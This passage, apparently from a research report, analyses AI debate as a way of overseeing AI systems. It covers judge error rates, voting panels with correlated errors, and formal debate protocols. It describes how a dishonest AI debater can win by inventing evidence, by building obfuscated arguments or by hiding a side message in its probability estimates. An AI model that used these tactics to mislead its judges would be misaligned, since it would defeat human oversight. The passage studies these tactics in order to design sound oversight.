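| Rahman, Issaka and colleagues | 68 | Citations | 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 92 | Nothing | 41% | 49% | 58% |

The judge's final error rate is what matters for a debate protocol, but researchers usually describe a debate experiment as a success if accuracy rose. A larger gain in accuracy can come with a higher error rate. Judges in the two-turn experiment were no more accurate after debate and were wrong in 22% of the verdicts they gave. The 92 people who judged science and technology gained 16 points in accuracy but were still wrong 42% of the time.

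How much a debate helps depends mostly on what the judge would lack without it. Even a few honest quotations help a great deal if the judge can't see the story, because they otherwise know almost nothing. Judges who already have the story and the relevant quotations can often work out the answer without hearing any arguments.

Final accuracy seems to depend more on whether the judge can check what the debaters say, and it was highest where software guaranteed that quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues warn that without such a guarantee, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is right. Something similar happened in one of the debates about supersonic aircraft. One debater said that Concorde, a supersonic passenger jet, began commercial service in 1976. The other said that research had shown that reliable supersonic flight was not viable, and that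 nobody can ban "something that doesn't functionally exist". A judge who had never heard of Concorde had only these conflicting claims to go on, because the researchers had told participants not to look anything up.

Prior beliefs also matter, but their effect is hard to separate from that of checkable evidence. The judges who did best had no prior opinion, saw genuine quotations, and had more practice. Khan and colleagues selected and trained their judges over weeks, while each person in the main experiment on science and technology judged a single debate. No experiment varied one of these conditions while holding the others fixed.

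Difficulty is the least clear of the possible explanations. The questions about stories came from a set that people usually got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but right with unlimited time, so they were laborious but had definite answers. The claims about technology were simple to state, and one search would have settled many of them. Carro and colleagues wrote these claims themselves and no domain expert checked them, so a few of the "wrong" verdicts may have been defensible.

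Debate had a similar advantage over consultancy in the last four experiments in the table. Judges were right about 10 percentage points more often in three of them and 9 points more often in the other. The agreement is partly luck, because the 9-point difference is too small to be reliable with so few people, and the experiment with GPT-4 as debater found no advantage. Still, a competent opponent seems to prevent a moderate share of errors, and the remaining errors depend on the judge and the question.

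The bank's judge can read the whole function and run it to see what it returns for 2100, so the question is easier to check than any in the table. But the judge can't tell from the code whether February 2100 should have 28 or 29 days, because the code doesn't include the rule about centuries. If the judge can't consult a calendar, that part of the dispute resembles the one about Concorde.

### Keeping only confident verdicts

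Several of the experiments asked judges how sure they were, so we can see what would happen if only confident verdicts counted.

| Experiment | Verdicts kept | Share kept | Right among all verdicts | Right among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Judge told to abstain unless 75% sure | 78% | 78% | 83% |
| Khan and colleagues | At least 75% confident | 65% | 88% | 94% |
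| Carro and colleagues, pooled | Confidence of at least 85 out of 100 | 27.6% | 61.3% | 75.0% |

In the first row, "all verdicts" means the verdicts judges gave when the instructions encouraged them to abstain only below 60%. The last row starts at 61.3% instead of 57.6% because it combines the main debate experiment with the discussion experiments.

Confident verdicts were more often right in every case, but how much this helped varied widely. With trained judges and genuine quotations, discarding the least confident third of verdicts halved the error rate. With untrained judges and nothing to check, a quarter of even the most confident verdicts were wrong. The discarded verdicts in that experiment were right about 56% of the time, so the judges were mostly correct to doubt them.

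How often judges were right at 90% confidence also varied between studies. Khan and colleagues found that judges were right more often than the judges themselves expected. Michael and colleagues found that judges who gave 90% or more were overconfident, and verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. Anyone who wants to filter verdicts by confidence would first have to test how often those particular judges are right at each confidence level.

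With such a rule, the bank could treat a doubtful verdict as a reason not to install the program. It could also leave doubtful debates out of training, but if that removed most debates on difficult questions, the AI systems would get little training in how to argue honestly about them.

### Error rates for four tasks

Studies of debate and code review test different tasks, and neither task is exactly what the bank's judge does. The table gives the most relevant figures for each. In the first two rows, the miss rate is the share of defects that reviewers overlooked. In the other two, it is the share of false answers or claims that judges accepted.

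| Task | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a large change for defects | Tufano and colleagues: 50%. Wagner: 70% | Not measured |
| Searching a small piece slowly | Nichols: 32% to 63%, from slow inspections of longer pieces | Not measured |
| Choosing between two answers after a debate | Khan and colleagues: 12%. Carro and colleagues: 42%. Both kinds of error together | Not measured separately |
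| Checking one local claim that someone points out | Dong and colleagues: 56% without an opponent. Not measured with one | Dong and colleagues: 10% without an opponent. Not measured with one |

Wagner's and Tufano's figures are medians, and some of the documents and programs they cover are not large. Nichols's figures come from inspections that may have involved several people, so an individual would probably miss more.

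A judge who has to choose between two answers accepts the wrong one whenever they reject the right one, so most of these experiments can give only a single error rate. A debate about one function can have two different error rates, because the judge may be worse at recognizing faulty functions than sound ones. The COVID-19 claims were each true or false, so researchers could calculate both rates for them, but Rahman, Issaka and colleagues report only the combined accuracy.

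The fourth task is the one that a debate leaves to its judge, and it has the least evidence. Dong and colleagues' figures come from ratings of teaching videos, not from code. The consultancies give two rough comparisons, although they concern whole questions. Judges accepted a false position 40% of the time in the experiment with hidden stories and 63% of the time in the one on COVID-19. They rejected a true position about 12% and 16% of the time. (The 12% assumes that exactly half of the consultants in the experiment with hidden stories were honest.)

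These three experiments are very different, but they all suggest that people who hear only one side accept false claims (misses) much more often than they reject true ones (false alarms). This may be because all the arguments they hear favour the claim. Adding an opponent should make the two error rates more equal, probably by lowering the miss rate and perhaps also by raising the false alarm rate.

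### A working range

A reasonable estimate is that one judge will be wrong 10% to 30% of the time, with 20% as a working figure, when the final question has a definite answer that the judge can check. This range is a judgement based on uneven evidence, not a statistical interval. Without separate measurements of the miss rate and the false alarm rate, we have to use the same range for both.

The lower end comes from the experiments with hidden stories. Trained judges were wrong 12% of the time and less practised judges 16%, though these errors include some cases where the official answer was doubtful. A final question should be smaller and clearer than a question about a whole story, so it seems a good judge could achieve a 10% error rate.

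The upper end of the range comes from the judges with opinions on COVID-19, who were wrong 30% of the time. The range excludes the 42% error rate from the debates on science and technology because those judges could not check what they read. If the bank's judge could not check either, about 40% would be the better estimate.

The middle of the range also fits the evidence on local claims. If half of the scores had been wrong, Dong and colleagues' experts would have been mistaken 33% of the time. In the other experiments, judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and the same improvement here would lower the error rate to about 23%. This calculation is crude, because a debate between two AI systems about a function may help a judge much more than one about the pacing of a video.

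None of the six experiments reached Barnes and colleagues' target of more than 90% correct verdicts, except when counting only the confident verdicts of Khan and colleagues' judges. Still, even with a false alarm rate of 30%, a critic who attacks sound functions at random would lose 70% of the time.

"At random" is important there because the range is an average over questions. A judge with an error rate of 20% might have a 20% chance of being wrong on every question, or might be wrong 5% of the time on four questions out of five and 80% of the time on the fifth. The results on science and technology look more like the second case. After the debate, people with the right general belief were wrong 30% of the time and people with the false one 56%. If most judges share a false belief, their errors could be systematic.

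Testing judges before choosing them is probably the simplest way to lower the estimate, because judges differed so much in the experiment with hidden stories. It should also help to let judges run the code and look up outside facts, and to make them wait for a reply before ruling. Better debaters might lower the estimate too. Michael and colleagues' judges were right more often when skilled people debated than when GPT-4 did, and Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Persuasive debaters were relatively better at defending right answers than wrong ones, but the models had been trained in ways that encourage honesty, and the judges could rely on the quotations.

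The same skill could raise the estimate when the judge can't check the evidence, since it would then help a debater who invents evidence. Long working days would probably also raise it, because judges in these experiments decided only a few debates at a time. The table lacks the figure most likely to change the estimate, which is the error rate of people who hear both sides argue about a single piece of code. If that rate were 5%, most of the results on stories and COVID-19 would matter little for debates about programs.

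## What more judges and repeated judgements add

A judge who is wrong 20% of the time is a weak safeguard, but the bank can show the same debate about the same eight lines to several judges and go with the majority. How much that helps depends mostly on whether the judges make the same mistakes.

### Majority votes with independent errors

Suppose an odd number n of judges each give the wrong verdict with probability e, and one judge's error makes another's no more likely. The majority is wrong when more than half of them are, which happens with probability

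M(n, e) = Σ C(n, k) × eᵏ × (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. With five judges and e = 0.2, the sum covers three, four or five wrong judges:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

So five judges who are each wrong 20% of the time produce a majority that is wrong 5.8% of the time.

| Error rate of one judge | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
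|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 7.8% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| 56% | 59.0% | 61.1% | 65.9% |

Voting helps good judges much more than mediocre ones, and it increases errors when judges are wrong more than half the time. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, which "rests on a knife's edge" at 50% (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025, *Who Reviews The Reviewers*). The 56% in the last row is the error rate after a debate for people in Carro and colleagues' main experiment who began with a false general belief.

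The formula applies to misses and false alarms separately. If each judge misses 30% of faults and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound functions, a majority vote of five judges misses 16% of faults and raises false alarms on 0.9% of sound functions. The bank could instead reject the program whenever at least two of the five call the function faulty. It would miss only 3% of faults but raise false alarms on 8% of sound functions. This rule may suit the bank when it is deciding whether to install a program, but in training it would reward a critic for attacking sound code more often than majority voting would.

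A simple majority wastes information when some judges are better than others. Abramowitz and colleagues give the example of five judges who are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. Their majority is right 82% of the time, so the bank would do better to ask only the best judge. The optimal rule for independent judges weights each vote by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the judge is right. In this example, the best judge's vote outweighs all the others combined. To set the weights, the bank would have to know how good its judges are, which is another reason to test them first.

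### Verdicts that all the judges share

Now suppose that on a share c of questions, all the judges give the same verdict, which is wrong 20% of the time. On the remaining questions they err independently, as before. The error rate of a panel of five is then

0.2c + 0.058(1 − c)

If c = 0.25, this is 0.05 + 0.043, or 9.3%. Adding judges reduces only the second term, so no panel's error rate can fall below 0.2c, which is 5% here.

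| Share of questions with a common verdict (c) | 5 judges | 11 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 7.2% | 3.0% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 9.3% | 5.9% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 12.9% | 10.6% | 10% |

Shared verdicts also make agreement weaker evidence that the judges are right. When five independent judges all agree, they are wrong about 0.1% of the time. With c = 0.25, a unanimous panel is wrong 10% of the time, slightly more often than a divided one (9%).

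This model is favorable to voting in one respect, because it assumes that judges are independent on all the other questions. In the earlier example, judges are wrong 5% of the time on four in five questions and 80% of the time on the rest. A majority of three is then wrong 18.5% of the time and a majority of five 18.9%, hardly better than one judge's 20%. As the panel grows further, its error rate rises back toward 20%, because the majority becomes almost certain to be right on the easy questions and wrong on the hard ones.

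### Many questions with noisy answers

A debate may leave only one final question, but an organization that runs many debates needs many reliable verdicts. Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994), in *Computing with Noisy Information*, studied how much repetition this takes. In their model, a procedure relies on the answers to a series of questions, and each answer is independently wrong with some probability below one half.

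The basic method is to repeat every question and take the majority answer. Suppose there are k questions and the probability of any wrong answer among them should be at most δ. It is enough for each majority to be wrong with probability at most δ/k, since k such risks add up to no more than δ. The error of a majority shrinks exponentially as judges are added. For e = 0.2 it is never more than 0.8ⁿ, so

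n ≥ log(k/δ) / log(1.25)

judges per question are enough. The number of repetitions therefore grows only with the logarithm of k/δ. The exact formula for M gives somewhat smaller panels than this bound. For a total error of at most 1%, they are as follows.

| Questions | Judges per question | Verdicts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 10 | 21 | 210 |
| 100 | 31 | 3,100 |
| 1,000 | 41 | 41,000 |

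Ten times as many questions require only eight to ten more judges on each.

Feige and colleagues proved that some problems need even fewer answers. When checking whether at least one of N items is faulty, the total number of answers needed grows only as N × log(1/δ), so the number per item doesn't rise with N. They illustrate a similar saving with a sports tournament in which the better team sometimes loses. Each pair of teams plays one game in the first round, three in the second and five in the third. Fewer teams remain in the rounds with extra games, so the total number of games stays proportional to the number of teams.

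Determining whether the number of faulty items is even or odd needs the full N × log(N/δ), because a single wrong answer reverses the result. *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (2025) extends this to every yes-or-no function with high total influence. In such a function, a typical set of answers includes a sizeable share that would each reverse the conclusion if changed alone.

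These results describe how effort grows, but they are a poor guide to how many people to hire. For one family of problems with an error rate of one third, the 1994 bounds only placed the formula's constant factor between 0.05 and 434. *Noisy Computing of the Threshold Function* (2024) puts it at about 2.5.

Judges can also vote one at a time. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes plans fixed in advance from those in which earlier answers determine what to ask next. A simple plan of the second kind is to keep adding judges until one verdict leads by two votes. With e = 0.2, the result is wrong 5.9% of the time, after an average of 2.9 judges. A fixed panel needs five judges for about the same error rate. Waiting for a lead of four votes reduces the error rate to 0.4%, with an average of 6.6 judges. A fixed panel would need 15 to get about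 the same result.

All of this assumes that errors are independent. Asking the same person again is probably the worst way to get independent errors, because someone who believes that every fourth year is a leap year will still believe it next week, and may also remember their earlier verdict.

### How much extra inspectors find

Studies of inspection teams give some idea of how independently people find defects, although the teams mostly pool their findings rather than voting, so a defect counts if any member finds it. If each of n people independently finds a share d of the defects, together they should find a share 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. A smaller share suggests that they tend to miss the same defects.

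Panko reports two experiments with groups of three. In the first, by Philip Johnson and Danu Tjahjono, individuals found 23% of the defects planted in a program and the average group found 44%. In the second, which Panko ran himself, students working alone found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet and groups found 83%. *The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections* (Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) describes a third experiment, in which Schneider and others divided 27 graduate students into nine teams. The average team found 35% of the defects, and all nine together found 78%.

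| Experiment | Found by one | Found together | Expected if independent | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Tjahjono, three people | 23% | 44% | 54% | 0.33 |
| Panko, three people | 63% | 83% | 95% | 0.37 |
| Schneider and others, nine teams | 35% | 78% | 98% | 0.32 |

The last column applies the model of shared verdicts to defects. It shows the share of defects that everyone would have to find or miss together to produce the result, if people were otherwise independent. This share is about a third in all three experiments. With c = 1/3, a panel of five judges who are each wrong 20% of the time would be wrong 10.5% of the time.

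The close agreement is partly luck. Shared blind spots may not explain the whole shortfall, because teams also lose defects that a member has already found. *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* compared what team members had found alone with what the team reported after meeting, and the pooled individual findings were better for every class of defect. A defect was less likely to be lost in the meeting if more inspectors had found it beforehand.

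However, judges may share more errors than inspectors do. Directing every judge to the right function prevents many of the misses caused by skimming but fewer of those caused by a lack of knowledge, and people are more likely to share gaps in knowledge than lapses of attention. The judges on a panel also read the same arguments, so a misleading argument can affect all of them.

Carro and colleagues combined their participants' judgements into votes of three. Voting improved accuracy by about as much as it would if the participants' errors were independent, but 72 groups are too few to rule out that many of the errors were shared.

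Evidence on larger inspection teams is mixed. Boodoo and colleagues cite an experiment by Porter and others in which cutting a team from four inspectors to two made no difference to the defects found per line, while a single inspector did worse. A study at IBM found no difference between teams of three, four and five. But when Boodoo and colleagues had 16 professional designers inspect a design document and then combined their findings into simulated teams of 2 to 15, each extra inspector added to the defects found, though by less each time. They concluded that two inspectors were far too few. The simulated teams may have kept improving when the real ones didn't because their members couldn't talk each other out of correct findings.

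Pooling reviewers' objections also pools their false alarms. If three independent reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of sound functions, at least one of them will object to 27% of sound functions. In Porter's experiment, about 80% of the issues that inspectors noted while preparing were not true defects. *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) compared reviews with and without meetings, using 24 groups of three. Meetings took significantly more effort and did not find significantly more defects, but they were significantly better at removing false alarms. This supports having judges on a debate panel check each other's objections, provided that each first records a verdict alone.

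### Programs that failed together

The best-known test of whether people's errors are independent comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and they then ran all 27 on a million more.

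Six of the program versions never failed, and each of the rest was right more than 99% of the time. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 tests. They did so on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight versions failed at once.

Voting would still have helped a great deal. The average version failed on 702 tests. The published counts of joint failures imply that at least two of three randomly chosen versions would have failed together on about 37, or 19 times fewer. If the versions had failed independently, the number would have been about one. Knight and Leveson said their result showed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it doesn't work.

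Some of the shared faults resemble the bank's February function. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, several programmers tested for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. The researchers attributed this to a poor grasp of geometry rather than an unclear specification. Even the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

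About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the typical ones. Something similar could happen in a debate if the honest side's replies correct each judge's individual mistakes but not a false belief that most judges share.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing them of making inaccurate statements about it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) later replicated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, giving the same specification to AI coding agents from five vendors. These programs also failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance test.

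| Programs | Joint failures expected if independent | Actual joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The last three counts are so close that much the same inputs probably caused trouble in every language. According to Shape of Code, people often suspect that a shared specification causes shared mistakes, but no known published study has tested this.

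### Juries of AI models

Judging a finished answer is closer to a debate judge's task than writing a program is. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small AI models as judges of whether answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were correct. The best single model was right 89.55% of the time. The paper also tested all ten possible juries of three from the five best models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, and the worst was right 88.82%.

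If the best jury's three members had made errors independently, their majority would have been right almost 97% of the time. In the model of shared verdicts, the jury's actual result implies a c of about 0.95.

Laddha and colleagues explain this with a formula for the variance of the panel's average error:

(1/K) × e(1 − e) × [1 + (K − 1)r]

Here K is the number of judges and r is the correlation between two judges' errors, which equals c in the model above. With r = 0.25, five judges reduce the variance only as much as 2.5 independent judges would, and adding more judges can never reduce it more than four independent judges would. As r approaches 1, the benefit of extra judges shrinks to zero.

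The experiment probably exaggerates how similar the models' mistakes are. The judges were given a reference answer, yet the leading ones all scored close to 88% on two science tests and 79% on a test of everyday reasoning. This could be because an automatic answer key marked some correct verdicts as wrong. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that the key may misclassify a small fraction of cases, and a jury can't correct those errors.

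Letting the models discuss their verdicts didn't help either. Three copies of one model were right 87.04% of the time after critiquing each other's reasoning, compared with 87.81% for that model alone. When the copies disagreed at first, the discussion led a correct copy to abandon its verdict in 35% to 40% of cases.

These models are small and come from only a few families, so a panel of people with different training could easily be more varied. But the result is a reason not to count three similar AI judges as three independent opinions.

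### The price in hours

Suppose a verdict takes ten minutes, which is the limit Barnes and colleagues set for their judges and about the time it takes to review eight lines of code at 50 lines an hour. The table gives the smallest fixed panel that reaches each target when every judge is wrong 20% of the time.

| Target error rate | Independent errors | A quarter of verdicts shared (c = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
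| 10% | 5 judges, 50 minutes | 5 judges, 50 minutes |
| 6% | 5 judges, 50 minutes | 11 judges, 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 5% | 7 judges, 1 hour 10 minutes | Impossible |
| 1% | 13 judges, 2 hours 10 minutes | Impossible |
| 0.1% | 21 judges, 3 hours 30 minutes | Impossible |

If judges err independently, judging a debate reliably takes little time. Asking judges one at a time until one side leads by four votes would reach the 1% target in an average of 66 minutes. Without a debate to narrow the dispute, the bank would have to put all 1,250 eight-line pieces of its program to a vote. To keep the chance of any wrong verdict below 1%, it would need 43 judges for each piece, or about 9,000 hours of work.

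With shared errors, the bank can't reach a 1% error rate by adding judges, however many it adds. If a quarter of verdicts are shared, each judge would have to be wrong less than 4% of the time before any panel could reach that target. Improving the judges is a better use of the hours. Eleven judges who are each wrong 20% of the time need 1 hour 50 minutes, and as a panel they are wrong 5.9% of the time. Five judges would need 1 hour 40 minutes and be wrong 3.1% of the time if twice as much time per verdict, with a calendar and a way to run the code, halved each judge's error rate and left c unchanged.

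## How one wrong judgement affects a whole debate

A panel that is wrong 3% of the time may be accurate enough for one debate about one function, but it may not be when the outcome depends on many verdicts. Debate protocols differ greatly in how many verdicts they need. Some reduce a long argument to a single check. Others, designed for arguments in which nobody can find the false step, run the debate hundreds of times, and one adverse verdict decides the outcome.

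### One disputed step

In the simplest protocol, called cross-examination, the first debater, Alice, writes out every step of an argument. Her opponent, Bob, picks a step he says is false, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob wins if he can find it. He has no error to find if all her steps are right.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this protocol in *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026) to count how much of a debate the judge has to read. They treat a computation as a network of s logic gates, each of which combines two bits (0 or 1) into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of the gate he disputes. The judge reads that number, which is log₂(s) bits long, then Alice's output for the gate and the gate's two inputs, for a total of log₂(s) + 3 bits. For example,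 if the gate should output 1 only when both inputs are 1, and Alice wrote 1 for the inputs 1 and 0, she loses.

A computation of a million steps needs about 20 + 3 = 23 reads, and doubling its length adds only one. This number can't be reduced much further, because a question whose answer depends on all n digits of its input needs at least log₂(n) reads.

About 20 of the 23 reads only spell out the gate's number. A computer can look up the gate and show it to the judge along with the three values, so the judge only has to compare the output with the inputs. The debate therefore goes wrong about as often as the judge gets that comparison wrong, however long the computation is. If each of the 23 reads were instead a judgement with a 10% chance of error, at least one would be wrong in 1 − 0.9²³, or 91%, of debates.

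Checking a logic gate doesn't need a human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the burden of including human judgements among their open problems. In the bank's debate, one step would be the claim that the February function is correct. The judge's miss and false alarm rates on that claim would then be the error rates of the whole debate.

This depends on Bob having only one accusation. If he could dispute ten sound steps in turn and needed to win only once, a judge with a 10% false alarm rate would rule for him 65% of the time.

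### A judge whose answers vary

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) includes human judgement in the computation. Some steps in Alice's argument are the answers a person would give to questions such as whether a scientific study has a clear flaw. Alice predicts these answers, and real people judge only the step that Bob disputes. The protocol is doubly efficient because the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the people's work doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

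People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so one answer can't settle the dispute. Alice therefore states a probability at each of these steps. In one example, she is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because she expects three quarters of people to find a clear flaw in it. The debaters then draw a random number so that, with 75% probability, the argument continues as if the study were flawed. (Each supplies a number between 0 and 1, and they keep the fractional part of the sum, so neither can control the result.) If Bob thinks the 75% estimate is wrong, he stops the debate and many people judge whether the study has a clear flaw. Alice wins if the share who see one is close enough to 75%.

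The protocol keeps random errors as part of the argument. Suppose 80% of people would call the February function faulty. An honest Alice reports 80%, and one time in five the argument continues as if the function were sound. The guarantee therefore applies only if the whole procedure would still reach the right result more than two thirds of the time with answers this unreliable. One way to achieve this is to build a majority vote into the procedure. Alice would have to predict more answers, but people would still answer only the disputed question.

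The result also must not depend too strongly on small changes in how people answer. The paper measures this sensitivity with a constant K. If the probability of every human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result shifts by less than Kδ. In a long argument, K can be about as large as the number of steps. The number of human answers needed grows with K², so the protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

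Under these conditions, an honest Alice with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, and a dishonest Alice with a false claim wins at most 40% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap. A computer has also checked a formal version of the theorem's proof.

The number of human answers doesn't grow with the size of the argument, but it is large. The protocol in the paper requires 192 × d² × ln(100) answers to the disputed question, where d is 150K. Even with K = 1, that is about 20 million, because the test has to detect errors of a fraction of a percentage point in Alice's estimate. The constants presumably keep the proof simple. About 70 people would be enough to estimate a share near 75% to within 10 percentage points.

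The protocol treats people's typical answers as correct, so Alice can win by correctly predicting a common mistake. The 2023 paper leaves open whether debate can work when human answers are wrong on some questions.

The tolerance for small differences also gives the debaters some freedom. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that Alice can shift many of her probabilities slightly without changing the verdict. She could use the pattern of shifts to tell the judge something unrelated to the question.

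### Lies that nobody can locate

Both protocols require Alice to write out her argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the 2023 work, explains why this may be impractical. An AI system may solve a problem in a few steps that people can't judge, and a version they could judge would be far too long to write out.

One remedy is to expand only the disputed parts. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, Bob picks one, and Alice divides that one in turn. They continue until a person can judge what is left. This requires Bob to know which subclaim to pick.

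*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one debater, Bob, can't find the false claim in the other's argument. Alice claims that a very large number x is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Both debaters know from a fast test that x is not prime, so they know that at least one of her claims about the intervals is false. But to find out which one, Bob would have to find a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. He has to guess an interval, which Alice then divides in the same way.

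Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. It also arose unplanned in earlier debate experiments. If one subclaim in ten is false at each of three levels and Bob guesses, he reaches a false final claim once in 1,000 debates. A perfect judge would not help, because in the other 999 debates the final claim is true and the judge correctly sides with Alice.

The post suggests letting Bob give Alice similar problems with answers he has secretly planted. If she can't solve them, she probably doesn't know the answers to her own subclaims either. This works only for some kinds of problem.

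### Making Bob estimate instead of search

In prover-estimator debate, the protocol proposed in the 2025 paper, Bob gives a probability that each subclaim is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and she gains or loses in proportion to how far off it was.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so on average she gains nothing. If all ten are true and Alice knows it, she gains 0.1 every time. The debate continues on the subclaim she picked, with further rewards for spotting inconsistencies between Bob's estimates at successive levels. At the last level, a human answer replaces Bob's estimate.

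This arrangement lets Bob attack a true conclusion by expressing a little doubt about everything that supports it. If a conclusion needs all ten subclaims to be true, Bob can give each one a 10% chance of being false and still claim that the conclusion is certainly false, because exactly one subclaim might always be false. He receives only a small penalty for each estimate. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if reversing each subclaim with probability at most ε reverses the conclusion with probability at most ρε, whatever the pattern of reversals. In the example with ten subclaims, ρ is 10.

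A conclusion based on a majority is more stable. Suppose a claim is true if most of 90 papers support it, and 60 do. At least 15 of those 60, or 25%, would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. If each of the 60 had a 25% chance of being wrong, and the errors always came 15 at a time, they could overturn it every time, so ρ is 100% / 25% = 4.

If people misjudged each paper with probability 1%, the majority would be wrong at most 4% of the time. If the judgement on each paper itself depended on a similar majority, that limit would rise to 16%, and another such layer would raise it to 64%. These limits assume the worst case, in which errors occur together. If errors were independent, people who judged all 90 papers and were wrong 10% of the time would overturn a true majority of 60 less than once in 1,000 times.

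The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still side with the wrong debater on any particular one. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/256, while the human answer at the end can change the reward by as much as 1. The computation Bob needs also grows steeply with the number of subclaims at each level. The paper's bound includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims and far too large to be practical for 90.

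The definition of stability in the first preprint caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this, and the definition above is the corrected one.

### Picking subclaims at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments, with a guarantee that holds for every question, not just on average. Alice again divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then calculates how easily errors among them could overturn her conclusion. If the result is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random and they repeat the process on it. A person judges the final remaining claim.

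Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity, the same ρ as in prover-estimator debate. He gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that any set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest sum, which is ρ, and picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her false subclaims would change it, so their total weight is at least 1. Bob therefore picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ.

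In the example with 90 papers, Bob gives a weight of 1/15 to each of the 60 papers that Alice says support the claim. Any 15 of them weigh 1, and all 60 weigh 60/15 = 4. If she is lying about the majority, at least 15 of the 60 don't support the claim, so Bob has at least a 15/60 = 1/4 chance of picking one of those, even if he knows nothing about the papers. If Alice had said 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one mistake would overturn the majority and ρ would be 50.

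With three levels, each with ρ = 4, a false top claim leads to a false final claim with probability at least (1/4)³ = 1/64. One run of the debate will probably miss the lie, so the debaters repeat it with new random choices. After n runs, the chance of having caught the lie is at least

1 − (63/64)ⁿ

which reaches 95% after about 190 runs. That is a lot of work for one question, but judging every final claim in the tree would take 90³ = 729,000 verdicts. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if all it can do with human judgement is ask questions. With these numbers, any method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 answers.

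Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, arrive at a similar condition with a single AI system. Their checker tests a random sample of the human answers that a computation relies on. This is enough if changing a small share of the answers wouldn't change the result. They argue that this requirement is natural, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer being right doesn't mean much. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority of several people's answers. If the result depends on every answer, a checker has to verify all of them.

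For example, the claim that the bank's program is correct requires all 1,250 of its eight-line pieces to be correct, so ρ is 1,250. Finding a single faulty piece with 95% probability by picking pieces at random would take about 3,700 runs. Cross-examination is much better than random picking if Bob knows where the fault is. The 2025 paper suggests that if he doesn't, Alice should support her code with many overlapping tests, so that the case for it doesn't depend on any one of them.

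### One false alarm in 190 runs

Li and colleagues' theorem assumes that the final human answer is always correct. If the judge sometimes makes mistakes, the effect is easy to calculate as long as the errors are independent.

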